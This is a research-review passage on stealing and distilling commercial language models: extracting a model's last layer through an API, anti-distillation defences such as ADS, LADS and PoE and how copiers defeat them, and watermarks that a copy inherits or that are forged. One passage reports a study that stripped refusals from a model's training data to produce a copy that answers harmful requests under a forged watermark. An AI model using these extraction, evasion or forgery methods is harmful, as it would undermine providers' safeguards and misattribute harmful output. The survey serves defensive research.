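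In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this property on commercial models with ordinary API access. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada (hidden dimension 1,024) and babbage (2,048), apart from ambiguities like the one above. They also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

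The attack recovers only one of the model's many layers, and that layer can't generate text without the others. A competitor can learn something about the target's design from it, but it hardly helps someone who wants a working student model.

### What providers withdrew

APIs once commonly returned logprobs. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) write that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, and that few deployed models now return them. They describe a similar change to prefill, which lets a customer write the opening of a reply for the model to continue. DeepSeek's API supports prefill, and so did earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

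Restricting logprobs protects the target's parameters better than its behaviour. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments and Liang and colleagues' PIQA test, student models did about as well without probabilities as with them. The restriction does block methods that need the target's probabilities, including the usual form of on-policy distillation, but Hong and colleagues outperformed on-policy distillation using rubrics, which need only text.

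### Full traces, summaries and hidden reasoning

Reasoning is a more valuable part of the reply. An API can return the full reasoning trace, a summary of it or nothing but the final answer:

| The API returns | What a student can learn from | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every step, including wrong turns and corrections | Every step |
| Summary | The main steps and the answer | The main steps, as the summary describes them |
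| Answer only | The answer and any working the model includes in it | The answer and that working |

The strongest evidence for the value of full traces is DeepSeek's success in copying R1 into much smaller models. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI returns model-written summaries of its o-series models' reasoning instead of the full traces, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Summaries can also make a service respond faster, so limiting extraction isn't their only purpose.

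Students trained on reasoning summaries from commercial models still gained a non-trivial amount of ability in *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes research in which a separate model learned to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a target's summaries and answers. The reconstruction only has to be good enough to train on, so it can differ from what the target actually wrote.

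Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested what happens when the student sees no working at all. The target was Qwen3-14B, with its separate reasoning stage switched off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang collected the target's replies to 10,000 prompts, altered copies of them in nine ways and trained a student on each set by cross-entropy. The table gives the results for five of the nine, on competition mathematics (MATH-500, per cent correct), programming (HumanEval+, per cent correct) and conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10). The last column gives the average loss in the target's own scores when the same alteration applies to its replies, which estimates the cost to customers:

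| | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31% |
| Replies cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 5% |
| Replies cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7% |
| Wrong answers in 30% of replies | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 10% |

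Removing the reasoning from the training answers more than halved the student's mathematics score, leaving it lower than before training. It did not harm the student's programming, probably because a program already contains its own reasoning steps. Jiang concludes that training on bare answers taught the student to skip steps it needed.

The harm to customers casts doubt on this explanation. With the working removed, the target's own score in mathematics fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang's method alters a reply after the target has finished it, so cutting the working can't turn a correct final answer into a wrong one. Most of the shortened replies must have lost the answer or the format that the marking program recognises. If the training replies had the same fault, the student learned from damaged data, and we can learn little from the experiment about clean answers without working.

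It also overstates how much hiding the reasoning harms customers. A commercial reasoning model reasons before it answers, so hiding the reasoning doesn't make the answer less accurate. Customers do lose the ability to check how the model reached its answer, but Jiang's scores don't measure that.

### Small changes to the text

The last two rows of the table test the simplest ways of altering answers. Paraphrasing every reply had no measurable effect on the student. Its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 67.8 to 69.4, but the standard error is about two points, so the rise is within chance. Paraphrasing did make the answers worse for customers, mainly because the paraphrasing model sometimes broke working programs. Replacing 30% of replies with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score a little but did not reduce its mathematics or programming scores, and customers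 received the wrong answers.

Jiang suggests that a change which preserves a reply's correctness and meaning will also preserve its value for training. The evidence comes from one pair of models from the same family, and the copier used every reply exactly as it arrived. The main results also omit the student's exact scores before training, so they don't show how much it learned from the unaltered replies. If it didn't improve, the defence had no improvement to remove.

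### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, ADS, that changes the target's answers to harm a student specifically. At each step of writing an answer, several next tokens are often acceptable, and ADS favours those that would make a student worse if it trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it estimates the harm with a stand-in called the proxy. The provider first chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics, and computes g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters φ raises its loss on that task fastest. ADS then samples each token y from

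$$P_{ADS}(y) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\log P_T(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(y)\right), \qquad \hat{\Delta}(y) = \frac{\log P_{\phi+\epsilon g}(y) - \log P_{\phi}(y)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $P_T(y)$ is the target's probability for the token $y$ given the text so far, τ is the sampling temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence and ε is a very small number. The penalty $\hat{\Delta}$ compares the proxy with a slightly damaged copy of itself. It is positive for tokens to which the damaged copy assigns a higher probability than the proxy does, and ADS raises the probability of those tokens.

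The comparison estimates how training on each token would affect the task loss. A training step on token y moves the proxy in a direction that makes y more likely, and the effect on the task loss depends on how far that direction agrees with g. This agreement is the same whichever direction comes first, so the provider can damage the proxy once and see which tokens become more likely, instead of training on every possible token and measuring the loss each time. Each new token then requires two runs of the proxy, however large the vocabulary.

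Suppose the target can begin the next line of its working in three ways, and the temperature is 1:

| Next word | Target's probability | λ × penalty | Probability with ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Next" | 0.60 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| "So" | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| "Hmm" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |

The line still begins sensibly, but with the word that helps a student least. The intended damage comes from thousands of such choices.

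Savani and colleagues tested ADS with a 7-billion-parameter target copied from R1, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, the last two with 3 billion parameters each. The target kept an accuracy of 70%, while the student scored lower after training on its replies than before. Raising the temperature can harm the student as much, but only once the target's accuracy has fallen to 20%. The harm from ADS carried over to the student even though the defence used a proxy from a different model family.

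However, accuracy scores miss much of the harm to customers. In one published example, at a setting where the target still scored 71%, the reasoning opens with a run of unrelated words and a refusal to help with sales calculations. A correct solution follows, so the reply counts as a success. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that ADS can also switch the reasoning into another language. The paper calls this pattern anti-distillation hacking, because the defended model keeps its score up by giving the right final answer while spoiling the steps before it. Such a reply would be of little use to a customer who pays for visible reasoning to check it.

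### Retraining, rewriting and shared randomness

DOGe, a 2025 method, changes the target model itself instead of how it samples. The provider retrains only the last layer, the same layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered, to move the target's predictions away from those of a proxy student. This should add no computation when the model answers customers, but it affects every reply.

Trace rewriting, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2026, leaves the model unchanged. Instead, a language model rewrites each reply before the customer sees it, following a prompt to make the text less useful for training. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can also make the reasoning considerably worse for customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to limit this damage by altering only a few influential parts of a trace and keeping the rest coherent. It also considers how likely the copier is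 to notice the defence, since a copier who notices can respond to it.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes LADS, a defence against copiers who spread their queries over many accounts. Replies vary because software draws random numbers as the model writes. LADS derives these numbers from the meaning of the question and how many similar questions the account has already asked. One account gets fresh numbers each time, so its replies have the same distribution as under ordinary sampling. Two accounts that each ask their first question on a topic get the same numbers, so their replies resemble each other.

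Under LADS, the copier pays for many replies but gets fewer distinct ones to learn from. Suppose 50 accounts send 200 queries each. In the simplest version of LADS, which ignores the prompts, every account receives the same 200 replies, so the copier has 200 distinct examples instead of 10,000. Diao and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a student's training error and its error on new data. The bound is proportional to one over the square root of the number of independent examples, so here it is about seven times as large as without the defence. With real prompts, the size of this reduction in examples depends on how many kinds of question the task contains. Diao and colleagues report that three students of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored lower on mathematics and programming tests after copying a much larger Qwen model protected by LADS.

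LADS depends on variety in the target's replies. If the target gives nearly the same reply whatever the random numbers are, sharing them does little to hinder the copier, and RLHF often narrows a model's replies in this way. LADS also does nothing against a copier with a single account, whom the provider has to detect by other means. The guarantee to customers holds exactly for one account, but colleagues who ask similar questions from separate accounts may notice that their answers match.

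### A honeypot of useless facts

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, describe Knowledge Trap, a defence meant to waste the copier's queries. The provider prepares 1,500 questions and answers for a field such as medicine. They are factually correct but cover topics that are useless for the tasks it wants to protect, such as obsolete medical doctrines. Each answer mentions three of the other topics. When an account's questions look like extraction, because they are long, contain words such as "define" or the account keeps sending them, the API adds a sentence to its replies that mentions one of these topics. A copier who picks new questions from the names in earlier replies may then follow the links from one useless topic to the next.

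With GPT-4.1 as the target and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the trap lowered the student's agreement with the target by 6.2% on average over medical, financial and legal tests. Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for legitimate users. The effect on the student is small, and it depends on copiers using the target's replies to choose their next question. A copier with a prepared list of prompts, as in most of the experiments described so far, would never follow the links. The signs of extraction are also so crude that a medical student revising for an exam could match them and receive correct answers with odd historical asides.

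### The same defence against different training methods

Liu and colleagues tested ADS, DOGe and trace rewriting in MEA-Bench against three ways of training the student. They used the Qwen target and student described earlier, with 1,000 queries. Each cell gives average accuracy in per cent, followed by fidelity:

| | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 / −0.02 | 56.8 / −0.04 | 56.6 / −0.04 | 57.3 / −0.02 |
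| SODA | 57.7 / 0.04 | 58.3 / 0.04 | 57.5 / 0.04 | 57.1 / 0.04 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 / 0.14 | 59.8 / −0.07 | 63.8 / 0.18 | 62.6 / 0.09 |

ADS lowered the QEDKS student's accuracy by 3.5 points and eliminated its fidelity, but changed the other two students' accuracy by less than a point. The QEDKS student did slightly better with DOGe than with no defence. Liu and colleagues conclude that a defence's effect depends on how the copier uses the replies, so a change that disrupts one kind of training may not disrupt another.

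A simpler explanation is that the methods differ in how much they train the student. Without a defence, only QEDKS, which trains the student more, had clearly taught it something, so a defence could undo much learning only in that case. If this is right, ADS would also harm a SeqKD student trained for longer, as Savani and colleagues found when they trained for four passes over the data.

The small differences in the table are probably noise, because two runs of SeqKD in MEA-Bench differed by 2.8 points on the other pair of models. Liu and colleagues set ε, the size of the change to the proxy in ADS, to 0.01, a hundred times the value in the original experiments. Savani and colleagues found that too large a value distorts the estimate of harm, so the larger ε may have weakened ADS in this test.

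### Copiers who choose what to learn from

The evaluations above assume a copier who trains equally on every reply. Allouah and colleagues ask what happens when the copier gives more weight to the replies that look most useful. They describe the contest as a game, in which v(x, y) is the value of reply y to a student. If the provider may move only a limited KL divergence away from the original target, the best replies to release follow

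$$P_{released}(y|x) \;\propto\; P_T(y|x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

This has the same form as the optimum of RLHF, with the reward replaced by minus the reply's value to a student. ADS approximates it. The copier's best response reverses the sign, multiplying the released distribution by $e^{\eta v(x,y)}$. If the copier and the defender assign replies the same values and η equals λ, the exponentials cancel and the copier learns from the original target. A real copier can't fully recover that target, because the defence makes the best replies rare and the copier can't reweight replies it never receives.

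The formula also leads to a cheaper defence. Allouah and colleagues measure a reply's value by how much more likely it is under the target than under a proxy student. The released distribution then becomes a product of the two models' probabilities:

$$P_{released}(y|x) \;\propto\; P_T(y|x)^{1-\gamma}\,P_{proxy}(y|x)^{\gamma}$$

This method is called Product-of-Experts (PoE). In practice it combines the target and proxy models token by token. At γ = 0 the customer gets the target's output, and at γ = 1 the proxy's. Values in between give a mixture that avoids text only the target would produce.

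The table compares the defences on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), using the models from the original ADS experiments. The ordinary student trains equally on all replies and the adaptive one weights them:

| | Target's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to write a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

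ADS lowered an ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points and customers' accuracy by five. It lowered an adaptive student's accuracy by only five points, about as much as customers lost. On the harder MATH problems, ordinary students scored 9% under either defence, compared with 15% without one, and adaptive students recovered to 13%. The adaptive copier sent no extra queries and rewrote nothing, so a more determined copier could recover at least this much accuracy.

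PoE's replies were also easier to follow. A Claude model graded how well a reader could identify and check each step, and gave PoE more high scores than ADS on both datasets. One human rater, who graded 30 replies without knowing their source, mostly agreed with the model's grades. PoE is probably the better choice for a provider that wants to show its reasoning, although neither method gives much protection against an adaptive copier.

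Newer defences may be harder to undo. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) mixes unusual writing styles into the target's reasoning and reports that students still did badly when trained on a machine-paraphrased version. Jiang's paraphrasing also changed wording and order, but it did not hurt the student. Presumably, ordinary paraphrasing leaves the structure of a solution intact, while deliberately corrupting the style disrupts it more.

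### What counts as breaking a defence

The disagreement between these results comes partly from different assumptions about the copier. Libon and colleagues propose that every claim about a defence should state three things:

- the query budget, which is the total number of calls to the API;
- the data budget, which is the number of different prompts the copier has;
- the interface profile, which lists what a customer can send, how the provider processes the reply, and what comes back.

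Most evaluations set the two budgets equal, with one reply to each prompt, and assume that the API takes and returns only plain text. Libon and colleagues varied these assumptions for ADS, using 5,231 mathematics problems and settings at which the target still solved at least 70% of the test problems. They kept each change as small as possible because they wanted to show how much the assumptions matter, rather than find the strongest attack.

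The copier could recover much of the lost accuracy by cleaning the stored replies on its own computer, without further queries. After cleaning, every student scored higher than before training, whereas in the original evaluation students at the strongest settings had scored lower, which suggested that the replies were worthless. With twice as many queries as prompts, students at the three weakest settings did almost as well as those trained on undefended replies. Accuracy rose by about another five points when the API also allowed prefill, and larger query budgets recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at every setting.

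Libon and colleagues justify giving the copier extra queries with the matched-utility budget, which allows as many queries as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer to each prompt. Suppose the defended target always solves half the problems and solves the other half 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 70%, and an honest customer needs one query for each easy problem and an average of 2.5 for each hard one, or 1.75 overall. A stronger defence makes customers retry more, so it also justifies a larger budget for the copier. At the stronger settings, where ADS harms customers most, this budget was enough for almost full recovery.

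By this standard ADS fails under most of the settings a provider would tolerate, at least on grade-school mathematics with small models. It might still make a copier use more queries, which matters if queries are expensive or the provider limits them. But retrying helps a copier only if they can tell a good reply from a bad one, which is easy for a sum and hard for an essay. The case study therefore doesn't establish how well ADS would work on open-ended tasks, where reinforcement-style methods also did worst in the earlier comparisons.

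Defences of this kind also act only on what the student learns from the target's text. Javaheri and colleagues argue that they break easily once the student goes on to reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues' rubric method avoids relying on the text in a different way, because the target mainly gives short verdicts on the student's own answers. ADS or a rewriting model can change little in a yes-or-no verdict without making it wrong. The four evaluations trained their students on the target's stored replies, so none of them tested a defence against copying through verdicts.

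## Watermarks and whether a copy inherits them

A provider can also watermark its replies by adding a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a detector with the right key can find. Libon and colleagues class watermarks as a way to identify a copy after it has been trained, whereas altered answers are meant to make the student worse. Identification works only if the student inherits the pattern and the test rarely flags a model that wasn't trained on the marked text.

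### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the method that most later studies use. Before the model picks each token, the software takes three extra steps:

1. It puts the previous token through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token and secret key.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list.
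3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual.

Suppose γ is 0.25, δ is 2 and the model would have picked a green token 25% of the time. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the token's relative weight by about 7.4, so the model now picks a green token 71% of the time. The watermark has much less effect when the next word is nearly certain. A red token with a probability of 99% drops only to about 93%, so the model still usually writes "Obama" after "Barack" even when "Obama" is red.

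The watermark is therefore weak in text where the model has little choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the texts their detector missed were mostly of this kind, often passages the model had memorised. RLHF tends to make a model's replies less varied, so the same watermark settings probably leave a weaker mark after RLHF.

To detect the watermark, the provider recreates the lists from the text and the key and counts the green tokens, without running the model. Among T tokens, unmarked text should contain about γT green ones. The z-score measures how far the count $|s|_G$ exceeds that, in standard deviations:

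$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

One of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples has 36 tokens and γ = 0.25, so chance would give an average of 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The text has 28, which makes z about 7.3. They report a p-value of 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, which is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. A typical p-value for unmarked text is 0.5.

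The figure comes from treating the count as normally distributed. An exact calculation gives about 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, which is several hundred times as high but still negligible. The error matters more near the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which should wrongly flag 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. For texts of 36 tokens, the exact rate is about 9 in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that z-scores produce more false positives than expected.

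Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name twenty times adds twenty green tokens to the count. A detector can avoid this by scoring each repeated phrase only once.

### Why cross-entropy copies the pattern

The copier's stored replies are samples from the watermarked distribution. Suppose that, without the watermark, the target would follow "train" with "arrives" or "leaves" equally often, and that "arrives" is green. With δ = 2, the watermarked target writes "arrives" 88% of the time. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student does the same, so the student learns the preference without the key. Text it later generates by ordinary sampling shows the same preference.

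The amount of text a student needs to learn the watermark depends on how many previous tokens the hash uses. If it uses none, there is a single green list, and every token in the training data helps the student learn it. If it uses one, there is a separate list for each possible previous token. If it uses two, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion lists, and learning one does not help the student learn the others.

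Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tested this. (They are a different team from the one that developed MiniLLM.) They generated 640,000 marked texts of 256 tokens with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained another copy of the same model on them by cross-entropy. The table gives the median p-value for new texts of 200 tokens:

| Previous tokens in the hash | δ | Target with the watermark | Student, ordinary sampling |
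|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| 1 | 2 | 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 2 | 2 | 9 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 1 | 1 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.02 |

When the watermark used a single fixed list of favoured tokens, the student's text was about as easy to detect as the target's. When a hash of the previous two tokens determined the list, the target's watermark was just as strong, but the student's almost disappeared. More training would probably have strengthened the student's watermark somewhat, since p-values kept falling as Gu and colleagues added data and training steps.

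The watermark settings that students learn best also change the text most. Gu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability. It was 11.8 for the unmarked model, 16.5 for the target watermarked with a one-token hash and δ = 2, and 19.2 for the student. A provider who wants a watermark that survives copying may have to give customers worse replies.

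An inherited mark can also fade with further training. Gu and colleagues took models that had learned a watermark by matching the marked target's token probabilities and trained them on ordinary web text, which removed the mark. Copiers often keep training a student after distillation, for example with reinforcement learning, so a provider can't assume that the finished model still has the mark.

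### Testing the model instead of its text

A student may have picked up a preference too weak to see in one text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, built a test for such traces, using "radioactive" for training data that leaves a detectable trace in a model. Instead of testing one reply, they score up to millions of tokens from the suspect model. The reason is clear from an invented student whose tokens are green 26% of the time instead of 25%:

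| Tokens scored | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 52 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 | 7.3 | 10<sup>−13</sup> |

Sander and colleagues also choose the text for the test, because a student can show the preference only in contexts like those in its training data. If the suspect model's parameters are public, the provider feeds marked text through it and checks whether the token it predicts at each position is green. This recreates the contexts in which the target favoured green tokens. If the suspect is available only through an API, the provider has to use a much weaker test, prompting the model for new text and scoring the parts that follow token sequences that were probably in its training data.

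To keep p-values valid at this scale, the detection test scores each token sequence only once and skips sequences that already appear in the prompt. Without the second rule, a suspect model that repeated its prompt would appear watermarked, because the prompt contains the provider's green tokens.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark used a two-token hash, γ = 0.25 and δ = 3. The student, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. With access to the student's parameters, the test gave a p-value below 10<sup>−5</sup> when only 5% of the training text was marked.

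The p-value fell further when the provider knew more about what the copier had used, for example because it had kept all the replies it sent to a suspicious account. With the same 5% share of marked training text, the p-value was around 10<sup>−6</sup> when the copier had trained on 0.1% of the kept replies, although it varied by almost two orders of magnitude. The p-value was around 10<sup>−16</sup> when the copier had trained on 5% of them, and below 10<sup>−30</sup> at 10%.

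This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that a two-token hash left almost no mark after training on far more text. But they tested single texts of 200 tokens, while Sander and colleagues used a stronger watermark and pooled a huge number of tokens from well-chosen contexts. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) adds that the strength of the trace depends on the student's size and training method, and that a student is easier to detect when it fits the marked data more closely.

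The watermark did not hinder the copying. Sander and colleagues' student averaged 15.8% on four tests after training on unmarked text and 15.7% after training entirely on marked text. This is weak evidence, because the untrained model also scored 15.7%. But in MEA-Bench, the student trained with QEDKS did learn from its target, and its accuracy was about half a point higher with each of three kinds of marked replies than with unmarked ones. So a watermark can help a provider show that someone has copied its model, but only after the copying has happened.

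### LoRD's claimed resistance

Liang and colleagues argue that LoRD resists watermarks because the student learns mainly from its own answers, which don't contain the target's green tokens. LoRD still trains directly on the target's text in the regularisation term and the cold start.

The weight λ<sub>1</sub> sets how much the regularisation term counts. Lowering it from the default of 0.5 to 0.2 makes the preference between the student's own answers count four times as much as the regularisation term. When λ<sub>1</sub> is 1, only the regularisation term remains, and Liang and colleagues expect LoRD to be as exposed to watermarks as cross-entropy distillation.

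They tested this with Llama3-70B as the target, because watermarking requires control over how the model samples, which a provider's API doesn't give customers. They used a version of the green list. LoRD's z-score rose steadily with λ<sub>1</sub>, as expected from their argument. When λ<sub>1</sub> was below 0.8, LoRD's p-values were generally higher than those of the cross-entropy student, which means there was less evidence of the watermark. The LoRD students also had higher Rouge-L scores than the cross-entropy student, so the weaker signal didn't seem to come with lower quality.

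Liang and colleagues tested only one watermark, and their description of the experiment gives neither the number of queries nor the strength of the mark. If they used as few queries as in their other experiments, even a cross-entropy student would have seen very little marked text. Gu and colleagues needed about 160 million tokens for their results. Liang and colleagues also tested the text that the students wrote, a method Sander and colleagues found too weak. A student that passes this test could still fail the more sensitive one.

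Liang and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that LoRD brings the student to the target's distribution if it has enough samples. When the target watermarks its replies, that distribution includes the watermark, so a student can resist the watermark only to the extent that its copy is incomplete. Missing the watermark hardly matters to a copier who wants capability, because a preference for randomly chosen tokens has no value. But Proposition 2 and the claim that LoRD resists watermarks can't both hold in the limit.

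LoRD's ranking might also pass on the watermark indirectly. If training raised the probability of the target's green tokens, answers containing them would tend to rank higher. GAD could pass it on more directly, because its discriminator could detect a preference for green tokens and reward it.

It is also uncertain how far a copier could lower λ<sub>1</sub>. Without the regularisation term, LoRD failed to converge on German translation, so the setting with the least marked text is probably unusable. The amount of marked text also depends on which of Liang and colleagues' two cold-start rules the program follows, because one of them would replace most of the student's long answers with the target's replies. MEA-Bench's tests of inherited signals do not include LoRD, so they provide no independent check.

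### Signals designed to survive copying

The green list was meant for recognising machine-written text, and any mark it leaves in a student is a side effect. Newer methods aim to mark the student. Researchers including developers of the green list and of antidistillation sampling presented antidistillation fingerprinting at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. *ReasMark*, from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is a watermark for attributing a model's reasoning after distillation. Long reasoning traces provide more tokens that can carry a watermark, but only if the API shows them.

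Liu and colleagues tested three signals in MEA-Bench: antidistillation fingerprinting, a green-list watermark with Sander and colleagues' kind of test, and GINSEW, a 2023 method that hides a signal with a fixed frequency in the target's output. For each, they trained students on 1,000 marked replies from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They also ran the detector on students trained on unmarked replies, which shows what score to expect when there is nothing to inherit. The table gives p-values for the first two signals:

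| | Green list: unmarked replies | Green list: marked replies | Fingerprinting: unmarked replies | Fingerprinting: marked replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| SODA | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| QEDKS | 2.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Marked replies never produced clear evidence that was absent with unmarked ones. Liu and colleagues report that GINSEW separated marked from unmarked replies most clearly for QEDKS, but all of its signal-to-noise scores were below 10<sup>−19</sup>, so the differences between them are probably rounding errors.

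This is a poor test of whether signals survive a serious attempt at copying. SeqKD hardly changed its student, which therefore had almost no chance to inherit a mark from the target's text. The green-list version also used a context of four tokens, which should be even harder to learn than the two-token hash that Gu and colleagues' student failed to reproduce in short texts. Still, the results suggest that a provider can't count on finding its mark in a copy made with a small budget and light training.

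In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama students for three passes on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from GLM-4-9b-chat, 200 times MEA-Bench's budget. They marked the pairs with either the green list or Google's SynthID-Text. They also tested attempts to remove the mark before and after training, and measured how much knowledge the students retained.

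### What rewriting costs the copier

Liu and colleagues measured the cost of rewriting marked replies before training, using the Llama target and student from their main comparison and SeqKD. The table gives the results for the green-list watermark:

| Replies used for training | Accuracy | Fidelity | Detector's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 58.3% | 0.374 | 0.90 |
| Marked | 58.1% | 0.377 | 0.31 |
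| Marked, then paraphrased by a model | 56.1% | 0.173 | 0.53 |
| Marked, then machine-translated and back | 48.6% | 0.088 | 0.80 |

Rewriting reduced the student's fidelity by more than half, and results were similar for the other two signals. Translation also lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points, depending on the signal. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.1 to 3.6 points, which may be little more than the variation between runs. This fits Jiang's finding that a student learned as much mathematics from paraphrased replies as from the originals. Rewriting may therefore matter little to a copier who wants capability, but it makes the copy much less faithful.

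Liu and colleagues write that both kinds of rewriting weaken the green-list signal. The p-value did rise, but it was already 0.31 before any rewriting, which is no evidence of a watermark. They acknowledge that rewriting can only count as evasion if there was a signal to remove. The table clearly shows the drawbacks of rewriting, but it can't show whether the copier benefits.

### When the test accuses the wrong model

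The most worrying result in MEA-Bench is the p-value of 2.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> for a QEDKS student trained only on unmarked replies. By the test's calculation, such a score would arise by chance about once in 40 million times. Liu and colleagues don't explain the result. The score was almost identical after training on marked replies, so it probably reflects something about the student or the test prompts rather than the watermark. Without the unmarked student for comparison, the marked student's score would have looked like proof that it had inherited the watermark.

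Pooling millions of tokens makes this kind of error more likely. In the earlier example, a student whose tokens were green 26% of the time gave a p-value of 10<sup>−13</sup> over 100,000 tokens. The p-value would be the same whether the extra percentage point came from marked training data or from some other bias.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how the radioactivity test can wrongly flag a model that was not trained on watermarked text, even when the p-value is calculated exactly. For one such model, two versions of the green list correctly gave high p-values, 0.93 and 0.76, but another scheme, WaterMax, gave 10<sup>−6</sup>. WaterMax selects text that already happens to score well on the watermark test, so its green tokens are often ones that any similar model would predict. The p-value calculation assumes that the predictions of a model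 not trained on the watermarked text are unrelated to the green lists, which is not true for WaterMax.

A provider can guard against this by running the same test on several models that can't have seen its marked text, especially models similar to the suspect. It usually can't train a second version of the suspect on unmarked replies, as Liu and colleagues did.

Comparing answers without any watermark can be even less reliable. Liu and colleagues tested DuFFin, which asks a suspect model a fixed set of questions and measures how often it agrees with the target. They compared three students trained on the target's replies with four models that weren't:

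| Model | Trained on the target's replies? | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 0.705 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 0.547 |
| QEDKS student | Yes | 0.467 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the students' starting point | No | 0.278 |
| SODA student | Yes | 0.254 |
| SeqKD student | Yes | 0.252 |

In only 2 of the 12 possible pairings of a copy with an unrelated model, the copy agreed with the target more often than the unrelated model did. Guessing would give 6. A smaller model from the target's own developer agreed with the target most often. Two models can agree because they learned from similar data or because both answer correctly.

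### Forged marks and false claims

A watermark that passes from a model to its copy might expose the copy, but it also lets someone forge the mark. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this by training Alpaca on watermarked replies from Llama 2-Chat, a model that refuses harmful requests, after removing the refusals. The resulting model answered 71% of the questions in a test of harmful requests, while Llama 2-Chat answered none. Its harmful answers, typically about 600 tokens long, had a median p-value of 0.002 for the watermark. Anyone who relied on the watermark could blame Llama 2-Chat's developer for text that Llama 2-Chat would have refused to write.

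Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can help recognise machine-written text but shouldn't be used to attribute it to a particular model. *DITTO*, published in 2026, develops the same kind of forgery, using distillation to reproduce another model's watermark.

A detected watermark supports some claims of copying better than others. If a provider finds its mark in a text, the text could have come from the provider's own model, a copy of it or someone forging the mark. If the provider finds the mark in a model's predictions and has ruled out a false positive, the model was probably trained on marked text. That doesn't show that the model's developer collected the text through the API. Sander and colleagues point out that synthetic text can enter training data by accident, for example when people hired to write examples use ChatGPT. The developer might also have used a public dataset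 that somebody else collected, or the output of another copy that had inherited the mark.

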